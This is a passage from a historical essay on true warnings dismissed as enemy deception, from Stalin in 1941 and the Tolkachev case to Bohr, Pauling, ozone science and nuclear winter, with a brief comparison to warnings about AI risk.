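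Germany did deceive Stalin, and he believed the deception. Murphy prints two letters from Hitler to Stalin, found in published Russian sources, in which Hitler says he has moved troops east to protect them from British bombing and to conceal preparations for invading Britain. He gives his word "as a head of state" that Germany will not attack. Some historians doubt that the letters are genuine, though Steury thinks they are difficult to dismiss out of hand. In the second letter, Hitler also warns that one of his generals might start a conflict without his approval, and asks Stalin not to respond to provocations. That would fit Stalin's behaviour on 22 June, when he at first insisted that the attack must be sabre-rattling by German generals, and hours passed before he issued a general order to fight back (Mallinson, 2021).

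Whaley thought German deception was the main reason for the surprise. He disagreed with Wohlstetter's picture of signals lost in noise because he thought the Germans had given Stalin a clear and attractive alternative explanation, that Hitler was massing troops to support an ultimatum and would make demands before he fought. Stalin could then accept nearly everything his agents told him about the build-up and still expect time to negotiate. Stalin suspected the true reports and trusted the planted story, which is the pattern Heuer described.

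#### Murphy and Gorodetsky on Stalin's reasons

Murphy, a retired CIA officer, reconstructs what Soviet intelligence told Stalin and concludes that it served him well. Steury agrees and blames Stalin alone for ignoring it. In *Grand Delusion* (1999), the historian Gabriel Gorodetsky portrays Stalin as a cautious statesman who misjudged the situation. This Stalin was playing for time, convinced that Britain wanted to drag him into the war and hopeful that he could still bargain with Hitler. In Gorodetsky's view, Stalin kept troops near the border as a show of force, intending to rebuild his army behind it while Germany was busy in the west.

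Steury thinks the two accounts fit together, and for the facts they mostly do. They have different implications, though. If Murphy is right, a better leader with the same intelligence service would have been ready. If Gorodetsky is right, a reasonably competent leader could make the same mistake, because the suspicion of Britain followed from a sensible reading of British interests. (Viktor Suvorov, a former Soviet officer, has argued instead that Stalin was about to attack Germany himself. Gorodetsky (1989) criticises him for not consulting the extensive Western literature, and Steury notes that few historians think the Red Army was ready for such an offensive.)

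Stalin might not have mobilised even if he had trusted his sources. He was convinced that Hitler would settle with Britain before turning east, and he feared that mobilising would itself provoke a war. Those beliefs alone might have led him to dismiss a few reports from people he trusted, but they could hardly have led him to dismiss dozens of reports from several countries as well as what his own border troops could see. Assuming deception allowed him to discount all of that at once, so suspicion seems to have been a large part of why he dismissed the warnings. But most of the evidence concerns one ruler, in a system where contradicting him could be fatal.

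### A volunteer the CIA would not answer

The CIA made a similar but smaller mistake, though its officers had no dictator to please. Royden (2003) describes it in *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky*, drawing on the agency's operational files. One evening in January 1977, the CIA's chief in Moscow was waiting at a petrol station when a middle-aged Russian asked if he was an American, put a folded note on the car seat and left. In the note, the man asked for a confidential meeting with an American official and included sketches of possible meeting places.

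CIA headquarters decided not to reply to the note from Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer who designed radar at a military aviation institute. The KGB regularly ran "dangles", apparent volunteers under its control, to identify CIA officers for expulsion and to learn how they worked. The note contained no name and no sign that its writer knew any secrets. The agency also had other operations under way in Moscow, and the new US Secretary of State was about to visit.

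Tolkachev tried again on 3 February, and again two weeks later with a note saying that he understood the fear of a provocation. The Moscow chief was now impressed and asked permission to respond, but headquarters refused. In May Tolkachev banged on the chief's car, but the chief ignored him. In December he approached a man at a market who had come in a car with American plates, and begged him to deliver a letter. This one contained two typed pages about the electronics of a Soviet aircraft.

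The sample persuaded the new Moscow chief, Gardner Hathaway. Headquarters had specialists evaluate it, and they found it very interesting but unlikely to do "grave damage" to the Soviet Union, which was apparently the standard a volunteer had to meet. This demanding standard had a logic, since the KGB would presumably give away some interesting material to make a dangle convincing but would be much less willing to give away material that really hurt. In January 1978 headquarters again refused contact. The Soviet government had just expelled an American official, and two CIA officers had to leave in 1977.

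By chance, the Pentagon wrote to the CIA in February to say how badly it wanted intelligence on Soviet aircraft electronics. The memo made turning away a genuine volunteer a more serious mistake, though it was no evidence that this one was genuine. On 16 February Tolkachev passed Hathaway another note, in which he described the problem as a vicious circle: he was afraid to identify himself on paper, and the Americans were afraid to contact someone who hadn't. He gave all but two digits of his telephone number and said he would stand at a particular bus stop holding two pieces of plywood, with a missing digit on each. Hathaway's wife drove past and read the digits.

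Headquarters now agreed to a call. On 1 March, before anyone had reached him by phone, Tolkachev handed over eleven handwritten pages containing his full name, address and place of work, along with more intelligence. He said he would give up if this failed. A CIA officer spoke to him by telephone on 5 March, fourteen months after his first approach. Senior managers still weren't convinced until September, when he sent three letters in invisible ink with further details of Soviet radar. The first proper meeting took place on New Year's Day 1979. American military experts later said that his material had saved them up to five years of research and development.

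Headquarters clearly held back out of suspicion. It worried about diplomacy and its other operations mostly because the note might be a trap, and it would have immediately answered a similar approach from someone it trusted. But Royden, a CIA veteran, thinks headquarters had good reasons to be careful. It judged that contact was too risky on the evidence it had, though it never concluded that Tolkachev was lying. It changed its mind when he supplied better evidence.

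Tolkachev was not warning anyone of a danger either, and a delay of a year or so did limited harm. His case is more useful for showing what a suspected source must do to be heard. He tried seven times and, by his own account, spent "hours and hours" walking the streets looking for diplomatic cars. If other genuine volunteers gave up after the second refusal, the CIA would not know about them. Some doubt about Tolkachev remained even after the KGB arrested him in 1985 and the Soviet authorities executed him the next year. Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA historian, has argued that he may have been under KGB control.

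### The Soviet war scare of 1983

In the early 1980s Soviet officials said repeatedly, in public and in private, that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. If they meant it, they might strike first. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, its yearly rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put some air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, told his handlers that Moscow had ordered its stations abroad, under a programme called RYaN, to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack.

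British diplomats took the Soviet fears seriously enough to send their ambassador in Washington to see Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the department's intelligence bureau thought the Soviets were running a massive propaganda campaign, and the officer who briefed Eagleburger gave him a sceptical account meant to "discourage the British". Some American officials suspected the British Foreign Office of using the scare to make President Reagan soften his rhetoric and delay the deployment of new missiles in Europe.

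In May 1984 the US intelligence agencies gave their formal assessment in the Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities*. They believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. They judged that Soviet war talk was mainly propaganda to discredit American policy and encourage peace movements abroad, and that it appeared in secret channels because the Soviet bureaucracy was repeating the propaganda internally.

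The analysts had some good evidence. The Soviet Union had not raised the readiness of its forces as a whole, and its diplomatic messages did not sound frightened. It had also avoided several chances to escalate, and took no action, for example, when one of its merchant ships hit a mine off Nicaragua in March 1984. But the analysts admitted in the same document that they lacked adequate information about the outlook of the Soviet leaders, about how Kremlin politics affected military operations, and about how Moscow had interpreted recent American exercises, which was close to the question they had set out to answer.

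A month later William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence, sent Reagan a memorandum with evidence against that conclusion. His warning staff had noticed that some of the unusual Soviet measures were expensive. The army had stopped helping with the harvest, tractor factories were converting to tank production, and soldiers were serving longer. Casey argued that such expensive measures made the Soviet expressions of concern look more genuine. The National Security Archive (2013), a research group that collects declassified documents, quotes Reagan's reaction: "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat". In August the agencies issued a second estimate that repeated their original conclusion in almost the same words.

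#### What the 1990 review criticised

The Board thought the agencies had understated the danger, but its main complaint was about method. It wanted analysts to set out each serious explanation in full, then weigh both how likely it was to be right and how much harm the United States would suffer if they wrongly rejected it. The explanations might have been Soviet propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin, and real fear. The May estimate had considered several hypotheses and conceded deep in its text that real fear was conceivable, but it had not weighed the harm of being wrong.

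Suppose analysts had put the probability of real Soviet fear at 20 per cent and of propaganda at 60. They could have reported that propaganda was the most likely explanation and still advised commanders to make the next exercise look less like preparation for war. Dismissing real fear could have led to a nuclear exchange, while unnecessary caution would have made training somewhat less realistic. In fact, the officers running Able Archer had no guidance. Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, recommended against raising American readiness in response to the Soviet alert. The Board called this fortunate, since he did not know what the alert might mean.

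The Board also describes a July 1985 intelligence estimate that examined the deception theory. If the war scare was a performance for Western audiences, the Soviets must have intended their secret orders to KGB stations to leak. The analysts strongly doubted this, because Moscow could not have known whether the orders would leak, or controlled when and in what form. The same test is useful for any suspected influence operation, because a message that the adversary tried to hide from its supposed audience is unlikely to be propaganda.

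#### Whether the fear was real

When the US government released the Board's review in 2015, the National Security Archive (2015) said it showed that the war scare was real. Historians who have worked in the former Warsaw Pact's archives are much more doubtful. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) finds that East German and Czechoslovak military intelligence knew Able Archer's scenario, recognised it as an exercise and described it without alarm. RYaN was still a small research project at the time. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the stage of nuclear use, when a leadership afraid of a disguised attack would have been most watchful.

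Miles also found that the Politburo, which had held an emergency meeting in September 1983 after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, discussed only domestic business at its first meeting after Able Archer. Several senior Soviet officers and officials later said that nobody had expected an attack. One told his interviewer that he didn't understand the special interest in this exercise. Miles concludes that the 1984 estimate was right, and Torigian (2021) endorses the finding in a review of the article.

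This evidence is strong on the exercise itself but incomplete, because the KGB's archives remain largely closed and the interviews took place years or decades later. It is weaker against the broader claim that Soviet leaders feared American superiority and what it might lead to. The 1984 analysts accepted part of that claim, since they thought Moscow was seriously worried about the long-term American build-up. The Board itself used cautious language about Able Archer in particular.

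The war scare is a poor example of a true warning rejected as deception, because the warning may not have been true in the sense that mattered. If Miles is right, the analysts who suspected propaganda were largely correct, though still too confident given how much they said they did not know. Taking the warning seriously did no obvious harm. Torigian, drawing on a book by Miles, notes that Reagan's belief that the Soviet fear was real helped lead him to seek a more stable relationship with Moscow.

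### The American warning before the Crocus City Hall attack

On 7 March 2024 the US embassy in Moscow published a security alert saying that extremists had imminent plans to attack large gatherings in the city, including concerts, and advising Americans to avoid them for the next 48 hours. American officials also warned the Russian government privately. Relations between the two countries were very bad. Washington had publicised Russia's plans to invade Ukraine two years earlier, and a Russian presidential election was about to begin.

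On 19 March President Putin told the leadership of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, that recent Western statements about possible terrorist attacks were provocative. He said they resembled outright blackmail and an attempt to frighten and destabilise Russian society. Three days later gunmen attacked a concert at Crocus City Hall, on the edge of Moscow, and set the building on fire. The official death toll that spring was 145, and prosecutors later put it at 149. Islamic State claimed responsibility, and American officials attributed the attack to its Afghan branch.

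The United States had sent the warning under a standing rule, Intelligence Community Directive 191, which dates from 2015. When an American intelligence agency acquires credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping, the directive requires it to warn the intended victims or the people responsible for protecting them, whether or not they are American. Officials can waive the duty, for instance if a warning would endanger a source.

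A rule like this should make an adversary's warning easier to believe, because the sender doesn't decide case by case whether a warning serves its interests. Russia had also benefited from such warnings. In December 2017 Putin called President Trump to thank him for CIA information that had helped Russia stop an attack in St Petersburg, and he thanked him for a similar tip two years later.

Putin's speech was a very clear public statement of the deception hypothesis, but it is much less clear that the FSB acted on that hypothesis. On the day of the embassy's alert, the FSB announced that it had stopped an Islamic State cell from attacking a Moscow synagogue. Press reports based on interviews with staff and concertgoers described tighter security at Crocus City Hall in the following days, including at a large concert on 9 March. After the attack, Alexander Bortnikov, the FSB's director, said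 that the American information had been general and that his service had responded to it.

American and Russian officials disagreed about how specific the warning was. *The Washington Post* reported in April 2024 that American officials had named Crocus City Hall to the Russians as a possible target. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, said the warning had not allowed his colleagues to identify the attackers. Each side had an interest in its own version, and neither has published the message.

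If the press reports are right, Russian officials took precautions and then let them lapse. The embassy's warning covered the next 48 hours, and the attack came nearly two weeks after that period ended. The Dutch attaché's warnings about Hitler's offensive in the west lost credibility in much the same way. The FSB was also devoting much of its effort to Ukraine and to domestic opponents, which could explain a lapse without any distrust of the United States. Officers may have concluded from Putin's speech that the danger was over, or that it was unwise to take American warnings too seriously, but no public evidence shows that they did.

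Suspicion of the West did affect the aftermath. Within days, Bortnikov said he believed the United States, Britain and Ukraine were behind the attack. Officials who believe this can treat even an accurate warning as a sign of the sender's guilt, because it shows that the sender knew about the attack beforehand.

### How a warning about a technology differs

In each of these cases, officials had real grounds for suspicion. Britain wanted Germany to fight the Soviet Union, the KGB sent false volunteers, Moscow wanted to stop the American missiles, and the United States was arming Russia's enemy. But these facts did not show whether the message was accurate. Officials in each case could test the message or take precautions without trusting the sender, whether by looking at the border, asking a volunteer for more information or guarding a concert hall. Only the CIA, which eventually asked its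 volunteer for more, clearly reversed its judgement in time to benefit.

In most of these cases the danger came from other people's intentions, so it was natural to suspect deception. Hitler really was trying to mislead Stalin about the attack. Nobody plans an AI accident, although a company may play down the risk for commercial reasons. An agency can also test an AI system repeatedly, which Soviet officials could not do with Hitler's plans.

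Other differences make a warning about AI harder to accept. The German attack and the Crocus attack confirmed the warnings within days or months, but someone who warns of an AI catastrophe usually can't give a date. Officials may then treat each year without a catastrophe as evidence against the warning, as officials in Moscow may have treated the quiet days after 9 March 2024. Acting on an AI warning is also likely to cost more than posting guards.

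The most important difference may be what the receiver has to do. Stalin's informants wanted him to prepare for an enemy, which is what armies and intelligence services are for. People who warn about AI often want a government to restrain its own programme while a rival continues a similar one. The war scare is the closest parallel, because Washington's obvious responses were to alter its exercises and soften its rhetoric, and the Soviet campaign's suspected purpose was to stop an American weapons programme.

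## Scientists' warnings of catastrophe treated as enemy propaganda

Between 1944 and the 1980s, politicians, officials and industry writers in Britain and the United States connected several scientists' warnings of technical danger with Moscow. Scientists who give such warnings usually sign their names, and other scientists can check their reasoning, so officials should find them easier to judge than an anonymous volunteer or a spy in Berlin. These warnings are the closest precedents for AI warnings because the people giving them were mostly experts and were often asking their own side to hold back a technology it was developing.

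### Niels Bohr and the arms race that had not yet begun

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from German-occupied Denmark in autumn 1943 and joined the Allied atomic bomb project as part of the British team. In July 1944 he wrote a memorandum for President Roosevelt, which he later quoted in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950). He argued that unless countries agreed in time on how to control the new materials, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace".

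Bohr argued that other industrial nations would be able to build bombs too, because the project, though immense, had turned out smaller than expected and scientists kept finding easier ways to produce the material and increase its effects. He thought nations could avoid a race only by opening their laboratories, factories and military preparations to one another, which no government would accept without a guarantee of common security. Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to approach the Soviet Union while it was still an ally. If they waited, he warned in a second memorandum, the approach might look like coercion. He also thought that talks would test each government's sincerity by showing what it was prepared to concede.

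Winston Churchill first heard much the same argument from people he trusted. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Britain's share of the project, wrote to him on 21 March 1944 that the world would have either international control or an arms race with the Soviets. Anderson suggested inviting the Russians to help design the controls, and added that Churchill's own science adviser, Lord Cherwell, agreed. Churchill refused then and again in April. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) shows from British archives that Anderson and his colleagues then put Bohr forward to make the case, hoping that his scientific prestige would persuade Churchill. Bohr and Churchill met for half an hour on 16 May. Churchill talked to Cherwell about other things, and when Bohr asked if he might send a letter, Churchill said it would be an honour, "but not about politics".

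Churchill had already rejected the message when it came from trusted colleagues, before he had any reason to suspect Bohr, so suspicion of an enemy does not explain the refusal in London. Hymans thinks Churchill badly wanted a lasting atomic partnership with the United States and only vaguely understood how much the bomb would change.

In April 1944 the Soviet embassy in London passed Bohr a letter from Peter Kapitza, a Russian physicist who had worked at Cambridge until the Soviet authorities stopped him from leaving the Soviet Union. Kapitza invited Bohr to work there. Aaserud writes in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* that Bohr and the British Secret Service agreed the letter might be a veiled invitation to join a Soviet bomb project, and that they worked closely together on his polite refusal. British intelligence therefore knew about the contact that later counted against Bohr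 in Washington.

Roosevelt received Bohr on 26 August and seemed sympathetic. Just over three weeks later he met Churchill at Hyde Park, his home in New York State, and the two initialled a short memorandum, published as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*. They rejected telling the world about the bomb, agreed that they might use it against Japan, and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". (The State Department's printed text, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, replaces the paragraph about Bohr with a row of dots.) Churchill then wrote to Cherwell suggesting that Bohr be locked up, or at least warned that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

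The people responsible for the project's security did not share this alarm. On 22 September Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, whether Bohr could be trusted and how Felix Frankfurter, the Supreme Court justice who had arranged Bohr's visit, knew about the bomb. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) records that Bush and Cherwell both vouched for Bohr, and that Bohr's refusal of a Russian invitation also came up. The next day, according to Bush's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush and General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, agreed that Bohr was unlikely to be indiscreet about the project's more secret parts.

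Clearing Bohr did not restore his access. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that the suspicion, even once allayed, had entirely ended Bohr's communication with the President. Bohr also wanted to see the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, but never could. In the summer of 1945 Anderson decided to keep him in London "until after the weapon has been used", and British officials found difficulties in arranging a flight.

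These people feared that Bohr would give away secrets, but none of them accused Moscow of composing his argument. Their fear had no bearing on whether an arms race was coming. Hymans reads the order at Hyde Park as a rebuke to Churchill's own aides. In his view, Churchill must have guessed that they were behind Bohr's diplomacy but could not risk fighting them openly. That is an inference from circumstances, and Churchill's anger may have been what it appeared to be. If Hymans is right, the suspicion of Bohr was partly a convenient way to end an argument inside the government.

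Bohr was also hard to understand. Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, worried beforehand about his "inarticulate whisper". Bush summarized Bohr's ideas as immediate disclosure of the bomb, its use as a threat against Germany, and British and American control after the war. But Bohr wanted a private approach to the Soviet government and controls that included the Soviets. Oppenheimer thought Roosevelt and Churchill had made a similar mistake and rejected a public announcement that Bohr never proposed.

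Bohr was right that there would be an arms race. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and within a few years both sides had hydrogen bombs. Nobody can say whether an early approach to the Soviets would have prevented this, since Stalin might never have accepted inspectors. But secrecy protected less than Churchill supposed, because Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall were passing information to Moscow from Los Alamos.

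Soviet intelligence did later try to use Bohr. In November 1945 it sent a physicist, Yakov Terletsky, to Copenhagen with 22 prepared questions. *What Bohr told Beria* (Wellerstein, 2012) compares Bohr's answers with the Smyth Report, the American government's published account of its atomic bomb project, and finds that he gave away little or nothing beyond it. Bohr would not say exactly how many neutrons a splitting atom releases, a number that helps determine how much material a bomb needs. When Terletsky asked about defences against the bomb, Bohr argued for international control.

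Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet spymaster, later accused Bohr of helping Soviet espionage. The Federation of American Scientists called his charges against Bohr and three other physicists "wholly unsubstantiated" in its newsletter. A letter in The New York Review of Books defended Sudoplatov by citing his 1982 appeal, which described the mission to Copenhagen. The mission is undisputed, but it is poor evidence that Bohr cooperated. Physics World's *Secret files reveal plan to kidnap Bohr* reports that British files from the same months mention a Russian plan to abduct him, which would have made little sense if he were a willing agent.

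Bohr's demands are better evidence of his independence. In 1950 he refused to sign the Stockholm appeal, a call to abolish nuclear weapons issued by the Soviet-backed organisation soon to be named the World Peace Council. He objected, Aaserud writes, that any approach had to start with a full exchange of information between nations. Stalin's government depended on secrecy more than any of its rivals did, and is unlikely to have chosen that demand for its propaganda.

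### Linus Pauling's petition against nuclear tests

In January 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition, signed by 9,235 scientists, calling for an international agreement to stop testing nuclear weapons. In a speech that year, published by Suffolk University as *Dr. Linus Pauling, November 16, 1958* (2009), he estimated that the radioactive material from each year of testing would kill about 15,000 people then living, through leukaemia, bone cancer and other diseases. He also said that ordering the test of one large bomb meant sacrificing the lives of 15,000 unborn children.

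Two years later the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which investigated Communist activity in the United States, summoned Pauling to testify. *Inquiry Subpoenas Pauling* (The Press, 1960) reported that the subpoena concerned Communist participation in, or support of, "a propaganda campaign against nuclear testing". Pauling had sworn that he was not a Communist. He answered questions about himself but would not name the people who had helped him collect signatures. *Anti-Test Campaign*, another newspaper report, quotes his explanation that he could not protect himself "by sacrificing the idealistic young people" who had helped.

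The subcommittee's acting chairman, Senator Thomas Dodd, defended the inquiry in a letter to the press. In *The Case of Dr. Pauling* (Dodd, 1960), he accepted that the great majority of signatories had acted in good faith. The subcommittee wanted to know whether Communists had taken a substantial part in organising the petition, and whether Communist propagandists had used it to support Soviet foreign policy. He wrote that the subcommittee did not judge whether Pauling's arguments were valid.

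Dodd distinguished between who wrote the petition and who promoted it, which is more care than many critics take. But even complete answers to both questions would not have helped anyone decide whether fallout was killing people. He also argued that a Communist never acts simply as an individual, but always under orders. On that premise, one Communist among Pauling's helpers would be enough to show that Moscow was behind the petition, however little that person had done.

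About 3,770 of the signatories, or 41 per cent, came from socialist countries, where a scientist might have found it awkward to refuse. An analyst could reasonably have given those names no weight. That would have left nearly 5,500 signatories, including 2,875 Americans, and the Soviet government had no comparable means of pressing them to sign. Their names showed that many scientists wanted a ban, but someone who wanted to know the risk would still have needed to look at the radiation research.

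In March 1961 the subcommittee accused Pauling of "consistent pro-Soviet bias" and alleged that Communists had exploited the petition as part of the Kremlin's "fraudulent peace offensive", according to *Pro-Soviet Bias* (The Press, 1961). These charges concerned Pauling's motives and the petition's amplification. The findings in the news report do not include a claim that Moscow wrote the petition, which Pauling had started and organised himself.

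Meanwhile, the government was acting on some of the same concerns. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had paused testing in late 1958, and Dodd conceded in his letter that the administration partly shared Pauling's position. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the United States followed. In May 1963 Dodd himself joined Senator Hubert Humphrey in sponsoring a resolution for a ban on tests in the atmosphere and under water. On 26 July, in his *Televised Address on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kennedy, 1963), President Kennedy listed less radioactive fallout among the benefits of the new treaty, which still allowed underground tests. The treaty took effect on 10 October, the same day that, as Past Daily notes, the Nobel committee announced that Pauling had won the 1962 Peace Prize.

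Pauling's exact numbers are harder to defend than his general warning. Fifteen thousand deaths would have been about five for every million people alive at the time, far too few to show up in national death statistics, so Pauling had to extrapolate from larger doses by assuming that small ones do proportionate harm. *Time* complained that he spoke without qualification about defective children when the genetic effect of fallout was "still a wide-open scientific question". *Time* had a point. Later studies of the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors have not found a clear increase in inherited defects, although radiation plainly causes cancer. Pauling may have greatly overestimated the genetic harm and still been right that stopping atmospheric tests would save lives.

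The episode is weak evidence about security agencies because a committee of politicians ran the inquiry. It apparently harmed Pauling more than it harmed the cause of a test ban, which had support inside the government and from people nobody suspected.

### The ozone layer and the KGB

In 1974 two chemists in California, F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. They argued that the gases rise into the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet radiation.

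Writers on the ozone dispute often mention that someone accused the pair of working for the KGB. EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, a tribute to Rowland by an environmental campaign group, cites a *New York Times* report that an article in the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* had implied that the two were KGB agents. This account is third-hand and does not give the article's date, author or wording. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, lists "the scientists are KGB agents" among the arguments that opponents used, so what was reported as an implication has become a direct claim in the retelling. No evidence of any Soviet role has come to light, and no security agency is known to have taken up the idea.

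The companies relied mainly on other arguments. According to EIA, the chemical company DuPont ran a full-page advertisement in 1975 asking for more facts before "a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence". Skepticblog's *Reflections on another environmental debate* (2012) quotes the chemist Harold Schiff on how the industry challenged each step of the theory. The industry said there was no proof that CFCs reached the stratosphere, that they split apart there, or that the chlorine was destroying ozone.

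Those objections were self-interested but useful, because scientists could test them. They did so in 1975 and 1976, and in September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that CFCs were a serious threat to the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Governments agreed to limit the gases worldwide in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, two years after British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. An accusation of KGB membership gave scientists nothing comparable to test, because a chemist's employer has no effect on how chlorine reacts with ozone.

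Attacks on the scientists' motives continued after the evidence had settled the main question. *The ozone backlash*, an article in *Science* from the early 1990s, describes critics calling the theory a hoax as the evidence for it grew stronger. By then the critics had little effect on policy. The KGB story is therefore a poor example of a government mistaking a true warning for an enemy operation. It better illustrates how easily an industry's defenders can use the language of national security, even to dispute a claim about spray cans.

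### The nuclear freeze

The freeze campaign of the early 1980s was much larger than any of these efforts, and Moscow did take an interest in it. The campaign's supporters warned that the arms race was making nuclear war more likely, and asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons under a mutual, verifiable agreement. Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, had drafted the proposal in 1980.

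In October 1982 President Reagan said that the movement was driven by "some who want the weakening of America" and who were manipulating many honest and sincere people. The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal* quotes him as saying at a press conference the next month that there was "no question about foreign agents" sent to help "instigate and help create" the movement and keep it going. He was therefore alleging that foreign agents had helped start the movement as well as encouraged it.

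Forsberg replied that Reagan's main source seemed to be Barron's *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, an article in that October's *Reader's Digest*. It described the "nuclear freeze" as the name of a Soviet campaign to win military superiority by persuading Americans to give up new weapons. Forsberg counted only three specific allegations against the freeze campaign in the article. One was that the campaign held its founding meeting a month after the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, referred to a freeze in a February 1981 speech. But Forsberg's proposal was already circulating in 1980, so the speech could not have inspired it. Brezhnev could have been copying the Americans, or both could have drawn on older proposals.

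Amplification was much easier to show. Soviet officials plainly liked the freeze, and some Western peace groups had taken money from the World Peace Council. The House Intelligence Committee took classified testimony about Soviet influence operations in July 1982 and released most of it that December. According to Siegel, the committee's chairman said that Soviet agents had had "no significant influence on the nuclear freeze movement". In March 1983 the FBI likewise reported that it did not believe the Soviets controlled or directly manipulated the movement.

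The White House read the committee's report differently. In *Presidential Press Conference*, a memorandum of 4 January 1983, deGraffenreid (1983), a member of the National Security Council staff, supplied a talking point to show that the report supported the President's "careful and limited statement that there is influence". Both sides could quote the same report because "some influence" and "no significant influence" are compatible. But Reagan's remark that agents had helped create the movement was neither careful nor limited, and deGraffenreid advised him to say no more on the subject.

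Reagan also had an argument against the freeze that did not depend on foreign agents or on doubting the campaigners' sincerity. He believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear weapons and would have little reason to agree to reductions after a freeze. This argument may have mattered more than his charge about foreign agents, because Congress voted before he made that charge. The Congressional Research Service (1982) records that on 5 August the House rejected an immediate freeze and called for one only after both countries had cut their forces sharply to equal levels, which was close to a proposal Reagan had endorsed.

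Despite the charge, voters in several states approved freeze resolutions that November, and the House passed a weakened version in May 1983. The movement then lost momentum, and the two governments never adopted the freeze, although in 1987 they agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. Because there was no nuclear war, it is hard to say whether the campaigners judged the risk correctly. The intelligence committee and the FBI reached a more careful conclusion about foreign control than the President had.

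### Nuclear winter

Another warning from the same years got a great deal of Soviet attention. In 1982 John Birks and Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist who later shared a Nobel Prize with Rowland and Molina, calculated that smoke from burning forests, cities and oil wells could darken the sky for weeks after a nuclear war. Five American scientists, Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan, then worked out what this would do to temperatures. Their paper, published in *Science* in December 1983, is known as "TTAPS" after their initials.

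They modeled how explosions would start fires, which would lift soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and cool the land beneath. In many of their scenarios, which involved several thousand megatons of explosives, temperatures inland fell to between −15 and −25 °C. They found that even 100 megatons, if it fell on cities, might be enough to cause freezing weather in summer. But they used a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air and so leaves out winds and the warmth of the oceans.

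Carl Sagan, a famous television presenter, announced the results in a popular magazine nearly two months before the paper appeared, and used them to argue for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. Soviet scientists did their own modelling, partly with American methods, and Soviet officials cited the danger in their campaign against American weapons. In a joint 1984 assessment, American intelligence agencies were sceptical of the science. They expected Soviet leaders to keep their own nuclear forces as they were while amplifying the idea as propaganda, and the charge of amplification was well founded.

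Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, claimed that the KGB was behind the idea of nuclear winter. In Pete Earley's book *Comrade J* (2008), he says that the KGB promoted a fake Soviet scientific report on the climate after a nuclear war to stop the United States from deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The KGB did spread false scientific claims in the 1980s, including the rumour that the American military had created AIDS, so the story isn't absurd. But it rests largely on his word, and the origins of the American research are well documented. Some of the TTAPS scientists had studied how dust storms cool the surface of Mars, and had then worked on the dust from the asteroid impact that may have killed the dinosaurs. Even if a KGB report did reach some Western scientists, it could not have determined the results of calculations that other laboratories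 repeated with their own models.

Those laboratories did find problems. By 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, using a three-dimensional model that allowed for the oceans, had found a much milder cooling, which some called "nuclear autumn". The TTAPS team had apparently overstated the effect in good faith, through a simplification they had acknowledged. Since 2007, however, groups using modern climate models have again found that a large war would cause severe and long-lasting cooling if enough soot reached the stratosphere. A team at Los Alamos has disputed how much soot would get that high after a smaller, regional war.

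The newest official assessment, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested in 2021, leaves the size of the effect open. It identifies major uncertainties and gaps in the data at every stage from the explosions to their effects on people. It calls for several research groups to run their models on the same cases and compare the results. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the National Academies also urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided.

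Even proof that Moscow was exploiting nuclear winter for propaganda in 1984 would not have shown whether the hypothesis was right, because that depended on physical questions such as how high soot rises. The US government seems to have understood this. While its analysts were tracking the propaganda, the Defense Department paid the National Academy of Sciences to study the hypothesis. In 1985 the Academy reported that the uncertainties were large, but that severe effects across much of the northern hemisphere were a clear possibility.

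## Comparison cases: real influence operations, other failures and warnings heeded

Two hypothetical agencies have each rejected four true warnings as enemy deception. The first rejected 400 warnings in all, so it was right 99 per cent of the time. The second rejected five and was right once. A historian who collects famous disasters will find four from each agency and see no difference.

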